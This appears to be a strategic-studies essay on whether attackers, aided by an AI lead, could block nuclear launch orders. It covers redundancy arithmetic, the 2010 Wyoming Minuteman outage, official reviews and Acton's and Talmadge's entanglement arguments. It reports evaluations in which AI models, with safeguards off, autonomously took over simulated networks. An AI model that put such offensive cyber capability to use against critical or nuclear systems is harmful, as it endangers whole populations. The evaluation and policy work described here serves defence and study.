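| 8 | 43% | 72% |
| 16 | 19% | 59% |
| 32 | 3% | 52% |

Extra routes help much less when the routes may share a flaw, and no number of them can bring the attacker's chance below *c*. With eight routes, halving *c* to 0.25 would cut the attacker's chance to 57 per cent, slightly lower than doubling the number of routes would. It could also be cheaper, if it only means buying a few components from a different supplier. Lindsay recommends varied systems as well as redundant ones, but warns that variety makes the whole harder to engineer.

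Routes also differ in how hard they are to block, and one hard-to-block route may protect a state better than many weak backups. If an attacker blocks two of a laggard's routes nine times in ten and a third, perhaps a buried cable, only three times in ten, all three fail together 24 per cent of the time. That is better protection than eight of the weaker routes would provide.

Every order must pass over two links, from the leader to the command centre and from there to the submarines, and the calculation so far covers only one. With eight independent routes for each link and *p* still at 0.9, the order gets through 32 per cent of the time. If the leader has only two routes to the command centre, this falls to 11 per cent, and even perfect connections to the submarines would raise it only to 19 per cent. Counting all the backup systems in a network can therefore make it look safer than it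 is. An attacker with much better AI might be able to raise both *p* and *c*.

### What official reviews found

No government has published an estimate of *c* for its own nuclear forces, and the American reviews suggest that for a long time the United States did not have one. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, spent 18 months on its 2013 study and took more than 50 briefings. It sorted attackers into six tiers, from those who exploit publicly known flaws to those who can spend years and billions of dollars creating new flaws in well-protected systems. The board put only a few countries at the top, naming the United States, China and Russia.

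The United States regularly tested its nuclear forces for reliability, but the board found that nobody had assessed most of the systems end to end against a top-tier cyber attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for silo missiles. Tests of separate parts could easily miss a shared flaw, which can lie anywhere between the sensor and the warhead. The board asked the defence secretary to make Strategic Command responsible for ensuring that NC3 and the missiles, submarines and bombers stayed available under such an attack.

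The board's most striking evidence came from exercises in which small Pentagon teams played the enemy. With a few days and tools anyone could download, they disrupted military operations so badly that the organisers usually had to start again without the intrusion. This is strong evidence about ordinary military networks in 2012, but much weaker evidence about nuclear ones, which have stricter separation and older equipment. The board did not report that anyone had disabled a nuclear force in an exercise.

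The board produced a second study in 2017. James Miller, one of its chairmen, told senators that American strike systems, including nuclear ones, had to work "even after the most advanced cyber attack", according to Federal News Network. The study also advised against connecting new nuclear weapons systems to networks by default. A year later the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review described the NC3 system as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could be true only at a single moment, and that technical defences alone could not provide enough confidence. Officials could see classified test results that the outsiders could not, but they also had a strong reason to sound reassuring, because admitting doubt weakens deterrence.

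All these findings are at least eight years old. They show that the United States lacked assurance, but they do not show that a fatal flaw existed. If the country with the largest budget and some of the best attackers to practise against could not rule out a shared flaw, a poorer laggard probably cannot either. It also cannot easily tell whether an intruder has already found one. Unal and Lewis point out that a state may not know in peacetime whether somebody has compromised its systems, and so cannot know how far to rely on them.

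### The Wyoming outage of 2010

An accident provided one real test of redundancy. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of all American land-based missiles. Each of the squadron's five launch centres was normally responsible for ten missiles, but any one centre could take control of all 50, so in theory the squadron could lose four centres and still function.

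The fault began in a single computer. Five launch centres share one network for checking the missiles' condition. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who said that one centre "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot. Signals on the network began to collide, which the Air Force compared to 50 people trying to talk on the same walkie-talkie frequency, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the trouble, then switched all 50 missiles to one centre. Four of the five centres were soon back on the network.

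Investigators traced the fault to a replacement circuit card that stood an eighth of an inch (about 3 mm) out of its slot (Burns, *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, Associated Press, 2013). The same thing had happened in 1998, but the Air Force never fully carried out the recommendations of the inquiry at that time. One remedy was to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing one.

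This was a common-mode failure, because the five centres shared a communications network and a small fault at one was enough to disturb the other four. If each centre had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in ten billion hours. Two known cases in 12 years show that the failures were not independent.

People who knew the system disagreed about how serious the outage was. The Air Force said that it never affected the missiles' wartime capability, because aircraft could have launched them by radio. Roosevelt, in *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident*, described it as an interruption in monitoring the missiles' status. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed reports that the intrusion and warhead alarms had also gone offline, and guards took several hours to check all 50 sites.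 John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called it "a big deal". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in about 300 shifts he had seen a single missile drop out three or four times, but never a whole squadron.

The backups within the squadron failed, while those outside it would probably have worked but were not used. Nobody ordered the aircraft to take over, so the incident does not show how quickly they would have done so. The other 400 silo missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected, which suggests that the shared flaw was confined to the squadron. But the crews were dealing with a peacetime fault that did not adapt to their actions. A human attacker could have waited for them to move control to the surviving centre and then disrupted that one too.

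President Obama ordered investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses, and they found some. *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a Gulf News article by former launch officer Bruce Blair, reports that one involved internet connections at Minuteman silos that hackers might have been able to exploit. An accident thus led the United States to flaws that routine testing had missed. An attacker can also lose secret access to a nuclear network without warning, because an unrelated fault may prompt a search that uncovers it.

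### Delay and denial

The outage lasted longer than the half-hour flight of a missile from Russia. If a real attack had come at the same time and the aircraft had not taken over, the warheads would have reached the silos before the crews finished their repairs. For a missile in a targeted silo, delaying the launch by an hour has the same effect as preventing it. The same is true for bombers at their bases and mobile launchers still in their garrisons.

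Losing communications for an hour barely affects a submarine's ability to retaliate from sea, since the order can arrive the next day. In *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, a comment on the Wyoming outage, the Federation of American Scientists asked what difference it makes to deterrence whether retaliation comes a minute, an hour or a day later. A delay does little to reassure an attacker that expects to lose its cities.

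According to the same comment, the outage could have endangered the United States only through an absurd coincidence. Russia would have had to be considering an attack at that moment, know about the fault, and believe that 1,550 American warheads were enough to deter it but 1,500 were not. This argument is convincing for an accident, but an attacker who causes the blackout chooses the moment and knows about the fault, so only the remaining 1,500 warheads protect the United States. A laggard with a few dozen missiles, most of them in silos, would have much less left to retaliate with.

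To stop submarines from retaliating, the attacker has to keep every communication route to them closed for as long as they can stay at sea, while the defender's engineers work to reopen one. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding each day, independently of the other days, its chance of keeping the submarines cut off is 48 per cent for a week and 4 per cent for 30 days. Even at 99 per cent a day, it would fail within 30 days about one time in four. Jamming ends when the transmitter stops, and Lindsay notes that defenders can often repair, bypass or reinstall a system once they discover a cyber attack. Cyber and electronic attacks are therefore much better at delaying communication than at blocking it for long.

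During an hour's blackout, the attacker could make the damage permanent by using missiles to destroy fixed radio stations, known command posts and perhaps the national leadership. Lindsay expects cyber attack on NC3 to matter mainly as support for other weapons. To retaliate, the laggard would then need a person or command post that survives both attacks, has the authority to give the order and can still contact a submarine. Britain's letters to its submarine captains, and Russia's Perimeter system for passing on a launch order if the leadership is lost, are meant for cases where contact is never restored.

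### The attacker's threshold

A high chance of success may still be too low to justify an attack. Let *q* be the probability that the victim retaliates, *L* the loss that retaliation would cause and *G* the gain from attacking. The attack is worthwhile only if *qL* is less than *G*. In the example with eight routes and a shared flaw, the attacker blocks the order 72 per cent of the time, which leaves *q* at 28 per cent if surviving crews obey and their weapons work. If retaliation would destroy ten cities, the expected loss is 2.8 cities, and it is hard to think of a peacetime gain that would justify that.

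If a leader regards the loss as 100 times greater than the gain, *q* has to be below 1 per cent. Against eight independent routes with no shared flaw, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of blocking each one. If its chance of blocking each route were only 90 per cent, it would need to be 98 per cent sure of a shared flaw that stopped all eight. It would have to reach this confidence without rehearsing on the real network.

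This is a strong reason to expect restraint, but the threshold can change. An attacker who destroys most of the laggard's weapons and expects to intercept some of the rest faces a smaller *L*, because retaliation may be only partial. More importantly, the formula assumes that peace will continue if there is no attack. A leader in a severe crisis may believe that the other side will strike first with some probability *r*. If that strike would do as much damage as the retaliation, the expected loss from waiting is *rL*, and attacking is the better choice if *qL* is less than *G* + *rL*. With *r* at 30 per cent, this condition is met despite the 28 per cent risk of retaliation, even if the attack brings no gain.

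## What an AI lead adds to the attacker's chances

Better AI could help an attacker block each route a launch order can take and find flaws that several routes share. Nobody outside government knows how well this would work against a nuclear command system. The public evidence comes from tests on simulated company networks, where results improved very quickly during 2026.

### What AI systems could do by December 2026

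The AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses two kinds of exercise to measure how well new AI models can hack. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must break into one prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, the model must work step by step through a simulated network of many computers until it controls the whole network.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models at a time when models' hacking was already improving rapidly. It scored 73 per cent on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.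 It also took over a small, weakly defended company network, a task of 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month later, a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved this range, which simulates the computers that control industrial machinery. Stuxnet attacked computers of this general kind at Natanz.

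The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

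The test conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards hardly matter here, because a government attacking a rival would use a model without them. The lack of defenders matters much more, because an unwatched intruder can make mistakes for five hours and still succeed. Even so, the improvement since April is too large for the test conditions to explain. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) warns that the models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

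### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, working independently of each other with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. Most software flaws are mistakes in one program, which its owner can correct. These flaws are in the mathematics, so they affect every program that uses the methods, however carefully it was written.

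The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings also do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers and based on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to adopt those standards in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

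American officials also offered reassurance while urging haste. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In its guidance, the NSA told them to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. None of these methods had been approved for national security systems.

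A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm could be an unusually bad common-mode failure, because a state might buy its radios, satellite terminals and cable exchanges from three different suppliers that all use the same algorithm. However, breaking encryption mainly lets an attacker read or forge messages, and does not stop a genuine message from arriving. In the American system, a crew also checks a launch order against a sealed card kept in a safe, and breaking internet cryptography would not reveal what is printed on it. Forged software updates would be a more serious danger, because they could open a path to the computers that carry the order. Russia and China keep the cryptographic methods they use in NC3 secret, so the findings may have no direct effect on their nuclear forces.

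The companies told the US government first, and they have not published when they made the discoveries. For a while, one nuclear-armed state knew of a weakness in widely used cryptography and its rivals presumably did not. An AI-leading power could use such a period to attack. But its own banks, companies and ministries use the same cryptography, and it can hardly replace it everywhere without telling anyone. The companies also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so keeping quiet would not have stopped others from finding the same weaknesses.

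A warning helps a lagging state only if the state can act on it. The NSA warned that organisations buying equipment without the new protection might later have to replace hardware at high cost. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency also wanted operators to be able to change algorithms easily, because researchers expect the attacks to improve. A poor state with ciphers built into 30-year-old radios may need years to make such a change. No one can be sure that the new methods will last, either. Anthropic had just published separate results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new standards. According to Matishak and Martin, the company said that these results had no practical consequences yet but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

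### What defenders gain

AI can also repair software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, code that many programs share. In some cases Claude first had to fix flaws it found. Because a separate program checks each proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Such work used to be so slow that verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

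A proof of this kind can rule out every flaw in the class it covers, but not flaws outside it. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof about software would not have prevented the Wyoming outage, which a misplaced circuit card caused, and it does not protect against a bribed technician.

Defenders also have the designs of their own systems and can test the real network, while an attacker has to guess. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace is an open question. He expects nuclear-armed states to use AI to protect their command systems, which are probably among their best-defended networks already.

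An AI lead reduces this advantage, because the laggard has to search for flaws with a weaker model. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and he expects Russia to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. In the Zero Energy results, GPT-6 Astra always took over the network and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, which suggests how much such a gap could matter. A laggard with only the weaker model could search its own command system, find no way in and wrongly conclude that there was none.

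### Physical isolation

Nuclear command networks have few connections to the internet, so an attacker cannot simply direct an AI model to break into them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons are hard to hack because they are simple, old and not networked, but accepts that AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. The paper probably overstates how hard the weapons are to hack, since investigators found internet connections at Minuteman silos after the Wyoming outage.

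Stuxnet showed that isolating a computer network can fail to protect it, but its makers still had to get the program into the plant. AI could help attackers find a way in. Pimpale suggests, for example, that it might identify disgruntled former employees of defence contractors whom a spy service could recruit. But recruiting such a person or placing a faulty part in a supply chain still takes time, and a more capable model does little to speed up either. AI also does not remove the physical limits on jamming.

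An intruder program in an isolated network cannot use the strongest AI models, because they run in large data centres and the program has no outside connection. Its makers have to anticipate most of the conditions it will encounter, as the makers of Stuxnet did, although AI could help them consider far more possibilities.

### Secret and unusual equipment

A model that has a copy of a program can search it for flaws much faster than people can. Pimpale thinks the old software in nuclear command systems almost certainly contains many flaws. Lindsay argued that each new target needs custom engineering. This is an obstacle partly because the work takes skilled labour, which AI is making cheap. A state that once had enough experts to prepare an attack on one command network might now be able to prepare attacks on several.

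The attacker still needs the copy, or a very good description. Zero Energy was new to the models, but their training data probably covered most of its components, since company networks mainly use commercial products. The data is unlikely to cover a launch-control computer that one factory made for one customer. In the near term, AI may be most useful for helping a spy service steal documents from ministries and suppliers, whose office networks resemble the test ranges much more closely than NC3 does.

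Stolen designs may also be out of date or wrong. Technicians replace parts and make undocumented repairs, and no drawing of the Minuteman system would have shown the misplaced card. A laggard that suspects theft can also plant false designs. According to Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author and a former White House technology official, the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI could help states plan military deception well enough to offset what better surveillance reveals.

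### Lasting access

An attacker has to keep its access until the day it needs it. Winter-Levy notes that the risk of discovery grows the longer the attacker stays, and that the victim might interpret the intrusion as the start of a first strike. AI could help the attacker hide and notice when the victim changes something in the system.

An AI lead might help the attacker more by shortening the preparation than by making its footholds harder to find. Suppose an attack needs ten separate footholds, and the defender has a 1 per cent chance each month of discovering any given one, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten survive for three years is 3 per cent. If AI halved the monthly risk, this would rise to 16 per cent. If AI instead meant the attacker had to hold all ten for only three months, the chance would be 74 per cent, even at the original 1 per cent monthly risk.

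Getting into ten isolated networks at nearly the same time would be very difficult, though, because so much depends on agents and deliveries. If the attacker waits for a crisis before trying, the defender may already have raised its guard. And if the defender discovered one foothold, it would probably search for the others, so the attacker could lose several at once.

### No test on the real target

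AI reduces this obstacle least. If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 99 per cent would take 299 successes in a row. At $50 a run, that would cost about $15,000, which a government could easily afford.

But all 299 runs would take place on a copy of the network. Winter-Levy points out that trying an attack on the real one could look like the beginning of a first strike, so the attacker has to build a virtual or physical model, whose accuracy depends on what the attacker knows about the network. If there is a one in ten chance that the copy differs from the original in some way that defeats the attack, no number of rehearsals can raise the chance of success above 90 per cent. AI can help analysts build a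 more accurate copy from scattered intelligence, but it cannot detect a change that left no trace in anything they collected.

### Buying time for a strike

For these reasons, the main writers on both sides of the dispute expect cyber attack to support a nuclear strike rather than replace it. Winter-Levy calls cyber attack both the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems and the most uncertain. He thinks its main use might be to delay the rival's response while the attacker hunts for submarines and mobile launchers. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, thinks AI helps more directly with cyber attack than with other ways of slowing a response, but he calls cyber attack the hardest of them to guarantee.

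They disagree about whether the whole operation could work. Pimpale's later article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), lists what an attacker would have to do: keep the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept the missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable.

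Cyber attack would help mainly with the first task. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in about ten minutes, while Pimpale expects leaders to need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks an attacker could use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay its operators. His rough guess is that a strike on the capital might delay the response by another ten minutes while authority passed to someone else.

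He also says the main danger of this plan is that the rival may detect the intrusion too early. The rival may then raise its alert level, send submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons. This could make the strike much harder, because the attacker would have to find weapons that a surprise attack could have caught in port or in their garrisons.

An example shows how much the delay helps the attacker. Suppose that each of the laggard's warheads is on its own missile and that the strike destroys 95 per cent of the missiles not yet launched, whether on land or at sea. The attacker then tries to intercept the rest. The laggard launches a sixth of its missiles before the strike arrives if there is no cyber attack, and none if there is one. The larger arsenal below, 600 warheads, is about the size that the Pentagon attributed to China in 2025.

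| Laggard's warheads | Launched before the strike | Left to intercept (average) | Chance that none arrives, 90% interception | Chance that none arrives, 99% interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 125 | under 0.01% | 28% |
| 600 | 0 | 30 | 4% | 74% |
| 60 | 10 | 12.5 | 27% | 88% |
| 60 | 0 | 3 | 73% | 97% |

The delay greatly improves the attacker's chances, but a strike on the larger arsenal is still not safe. Even with 99 per cent interception, there is about a one in four chance that at least one warhead arrives. If the cyber attack has only an 80 per cent chance of working, the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation falls from 74 to 65 per cent. The smaller arsenal is in much more danger, so a laggard with a few dozen warheads has good reason to fear an AI-leading power. A laggard with several hundred can still rely on some getting through.

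All this assumes far better interceptors than exist today. Pimpale imagines solving this problem with quantity, using a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space. Automating the design and office work that makes up much of the cost of aerospace products would pay for it. In his illustration, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each. Building interceptors would then be cheaper than building missiles to overwhelm them.

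His own figures cast doubt on such a large saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a half to two thirds. Production costs, which were 31 to 51 per cent of spending, would remain. To reach the tenfold reduction he expects, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and his interceptor example needs a hundredfold reduction. Part of this might come from cheaper components. He notes that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But companies would still have to pay for steel, fuel, test flights and launches.

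Pimpale thinks that an attacker could delay orders to submarines and mobile launchers, because they depend on a limited number of transmitters and satellites. Cutting off silos presents the attacker with a similar problem of cost, because a state can cheaply bury many redundant cables to them, and at some point attacking the silos themselves becomes cheaper than attacking the cables. He concedes that a prepared state would probably keep some ability to retaliate, and that inexpensive construction could soon close today's gaps.

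### AI progress and the rival's time to adapt

Winter-Levy argues that a dangerous window opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to respond to American submarine tracking, although the United States never gained the ability to disarm it. He is fairly optimistic because many countermeasures, such as decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, need no advanced AI and are within reach of a state that is far behind.

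Pimpale expects the AI-leading power to adapt faster than its rival. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead could gain the ability to disarm its rival within two to five years, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years to enter service even with very advanced AI. The difference is less alarming for NC3, because the lagging state can lay a cable or buy a different radio much faster than it can build a submarine.

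AI has advanced faster than some of the timelines in this debate assumed. Pimpale set his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He wrote that 2026 models could manage one-hour tasks with 80 per cent accuracy, and he expected models that could do multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s. By December 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also cited a common view that AI lacked creativity, which is hard to maintain after its discoveries in mathematics and cryptography. Estimates from a few years earlier look even more outdated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

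The ability to break into networks is arriving years before the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario that would make a disarming strike conceivable. He expects new satellites to take at least a year or two, and the United States does not plan to launch the first satellite of the radar constellation he discusses until 2028. For some time, an AI-leading power may therefore be able to delay a rival's response but have no way to deal with the weapons that survive.

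This gives the laggard time, if it notices the danger. Rivals can see and count satellites and interceptors, but Winter-Levy warns that a government could use AI to process the intelligence it already collects without rivals noticing. A government could also hide a new ability to find software flaws. The announcements of December 2026 publicly warned every nuclear-armed state, but the next discovery may stay secret for longer.

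### How certain a leader would have to be

Officials who wanted a first strike would have to persuade a leader to trust an AI system on something nobody can test. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would probably doubt it, and even if he believed it, he might still not launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. A claim that AI had blocked every route for a launch order would be even harder to check than a claim about the location of launchers, which satellites can at least photograph.

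How certain the leader must be of success depends on how much damage it could accept. In the view that Winter-Levy describes as dominant among academics, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. The rival school, which the US government has long supported, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so attacks on the opponent's weapons are worth planning even if some would survive. A delay that saved most of the attacker's cities would therefore be very valuable to the second school but nearly worthless to the first. This disagreement is about politics, so AI progress cannot settle it.

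The United States alone had nuclear weapons for a few years after 1945, a greater advantage than any AI lead so far, and did not use them to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy takes this restraint as a sign that public opinion and moral limits matter as well as capability. Goldstein and Salib suggest that an AI-leading power could win proxy wars and dominate much of the world without attacking anyone's nuclear arsenal, which would give it less reason to risk a first strike.

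Pimpale thinks the leading state might not need to strike at all. It could build its satellites and interceptors in the open and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. Cyber access is badly suited to this kind of pressure because a rival that sees proof of an intrusion can look for it and remove it, so the pressure would have to come mostly from the visible weapons.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to a RAND collection on the AI race in 2025, takes the most sceptical position. Rendall and colleagues report his argument that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome. He seems more likely to be right about a large and well-prepared arsenal, because the defender needs only one route that works, while the attacker needs to know about all of them. His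 argument is weaker for a small arsenal, or for the months after a sudden breakthrough, when a countermeasure may exist in principle but not yet be in the field. Goldstein and Salib rightly warn against both underrating what AI may do and assuming that it can do anything.

An AI-leading power could overestimate or underestimate its own technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that people often trust a new technology more than its performance deserves at first, and less than it deserves later. In the first phase, the leader might attack by relying on a capability it does not have. The laggard may also overestimate the leader's capability, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make it quick to launch in a crisis.

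## When conventional and nuclear forces share the same systems

A laggard can also come to fear a first strike after an attack that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Many of the satellites, radars and radio stations in NC3 also serve conventional forces, which gives an enemy in a conventional war good reason to attack them. If they are hit, their owner loses part of its nuclear warning or command and has to guess why. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment gave the best-known account of this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018).

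### From a conventional attack to a nuclear crisis

Acton gives a hypothetical example in a shorter version of the argument, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018). Russia is fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American missile defences are shooting down many of its non-nuclear missiles. The defences rely on the American early-warning system to detect launches, so Russia attacks it. But the United States relies on the same satellites and radars to warn of a nuclear attack. When they fail, American officers cannot tell whether Russia is trying to get conventional missiles through to targets in Europe or clearing the way for a nuclear strike on the United States. To the Americans, Acton said in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

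Acton calls Russia's move an "incidental attack" because the damage to nuclear warning is a side effect. He uses "misinterpreted warning" to mean the United States wrongly concluding that a nuclear strike is coming.

The United States might escalate even without making that mistake. Its strategy openly includes limiting the damage from a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons and intercepting any that the enemy fires. This requires sensors that can find mobile launchers and guide interceptors. If an enemy began to destroy those sensors in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they had to act soon or lose the option, which Acton calls the closing of the damage-limitation window. In a preface he added later, Acton wrote that he did not think the United States could disarm Russia or China, now or in the foreseeable future, but that political leaders might not understand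 how badly such an operation would go and might be reluctant to give up the option.

A weaker state may fear that attacks on shared systems are the start of an attempt to disarm it, and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Strategists call this crisis instability, and it is the main danger for such a state. Acton considers it the most likely route to escalation if the United States attacks Russian or Chinese systems.

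Acton thinks the victim is more likely to make nuclear threats or move its mobile missiles out of their garrisons than to launch at once. The attacker may then misread these steps, because launchers driving off to hide look much like launchers preparing to fire. Nuclear use would therefore take several misjudgements in a row, which makes it unlikely after any single attack. But a long war would include many such attacks, and both governments would be judging them with damaged sensors.

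### Shared systems in the United States, Russia and China

The United States relies on a small number of expensive satellites for both conventional and nuclear missions. According to SpaceNews, the key parts of NC3 in space include the Space-Based Infrared System, which detects missile launches, and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which carry protected communications. American officials acknowledge that their early-warning satellites and radars also alert defences against conventional missiles (Acton, Li and Zhao, *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, 2018).

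Schneider notes that sharing has become more common because digital data make it easy to send the same readings to conventional and nuclear users. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American system with fewer backups, so each shared satellite matters more.

A new weapon on one side can also turn the other side's nuclear sensors into conventional targets. Acton's example is the long-range glider, a non-nuclear weapon that a rocket carries to high speed before it glides to its target. Ground radars would mostly miss it, so early-warning satellites would be the best way to detect its launch. If the United States deployed such gliders, Russian satellites that had perhaps never played a part in conventional war would start to warn of conventional strikes, and American planners would have a reason to attack them.

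Russia's early-warning radars also track objects in space. This tracking could help Russia shoot down American satellites, so the United States might attack the radars to protect its satellites. Russia also keeps other aircraft at the same bases as bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons.

China is the most closely studied case. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argued that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's ability to retaliate badly enough for limited nuclear use to seem its least bad option. She gave the details to a congressional commission in *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (2021). China has nuclear and conventional versions of its DF-21 missile, in separate brigades that belong to the same bases. The brigades may share roads, depots and perhaps command networks. Even if their networks are separate, the United States might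 be unable to tell them apart. The longer-range DF-26 is even harder to identify as nuclear or conventional, because its crews can reportedly swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one. Every DF-26 launcher is therefore both a conventional threat to American bases and part of China's nuclear force.

Talmadge's clearest example is China's use of the same shore-based very low frequency transmitters to reach both its attack submarines, which hunt ships, and its ballistic-missile submarines, which carry nuclear weapons. The transmitters are large, cannot move and reveal their position whenever they broadcast. In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would want to silence them to hamper the attack submarines, but doing so would also cut China's leaders off from their nuclear weapons at sea. Sinking the attack submarines would further endanger those weapons, because the attack submarines protect the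 ballistic-missile submarines.

China could probably tolerate any one of these losses. It keeps long-range missiles in the far west, far from any fighting over Taiwan. Talmadge worries that damaged missile bases, silent submarines and holes in the air defences could together look to Beijing like the first half of a plan to disarm it. She points to 1969, when a border skirmish with the Soviet Union grew into a crisis. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, then three times believed that an attack was imminent, though Moscow never intended one. They even suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons.

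Her argument was stronger when China had only a few hundred warheads. With about 600, and hundreds of new silos far inland, China could lose all its submarines and still expect to retaliate. The argument is stronger for a small arsenal such as North Korea's, where one shared transmitter or missile base may be a large part of the country's nuclear system.

Chinese and Russian specialists have worried less than Americans about conventional and nuclear forces sharing systems. Almost everyone in the debate was American until Carnegie brought in Russian and Chinese authors for a 2017 collection by Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) found that Chinese experts were confident a war with the United States would not go nuclear, and warned that this confidence might keep them from noticing the risks. American experts worried more about reaching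 the nuclear threshold but were also more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. If both groups are overconfident, a war could escalate quickly from conventional strikes to unlimited nuclear exchange.

### Commercial satellites and the Viasat hack

Governments originally built their nuclear satellite systems as secret national networks (Shabbir, 2026, *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*). They now increasingly combine these networks with commercial systems. According to Robitzski (2026), Shabbir worries that the lines between civilian, commercial and military equipment in space are blurring.

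It is unclear how far this has gone. Space Systems Command's *Forging the Future* (2026) describes a four-day event in March at which the US Space Force discussed strategic satellite communications with companies, and its director for NC3 took part. Companies have always built military satellites, so the meeting is not evidence that launch orders will travel over a commercial network. If they did, an attacker could hit part of a nuclear system without knowing it. An attacker can guess that a missile-warning satellite has a nuclear role, but cannot see whose messages a commercial satellite carries.

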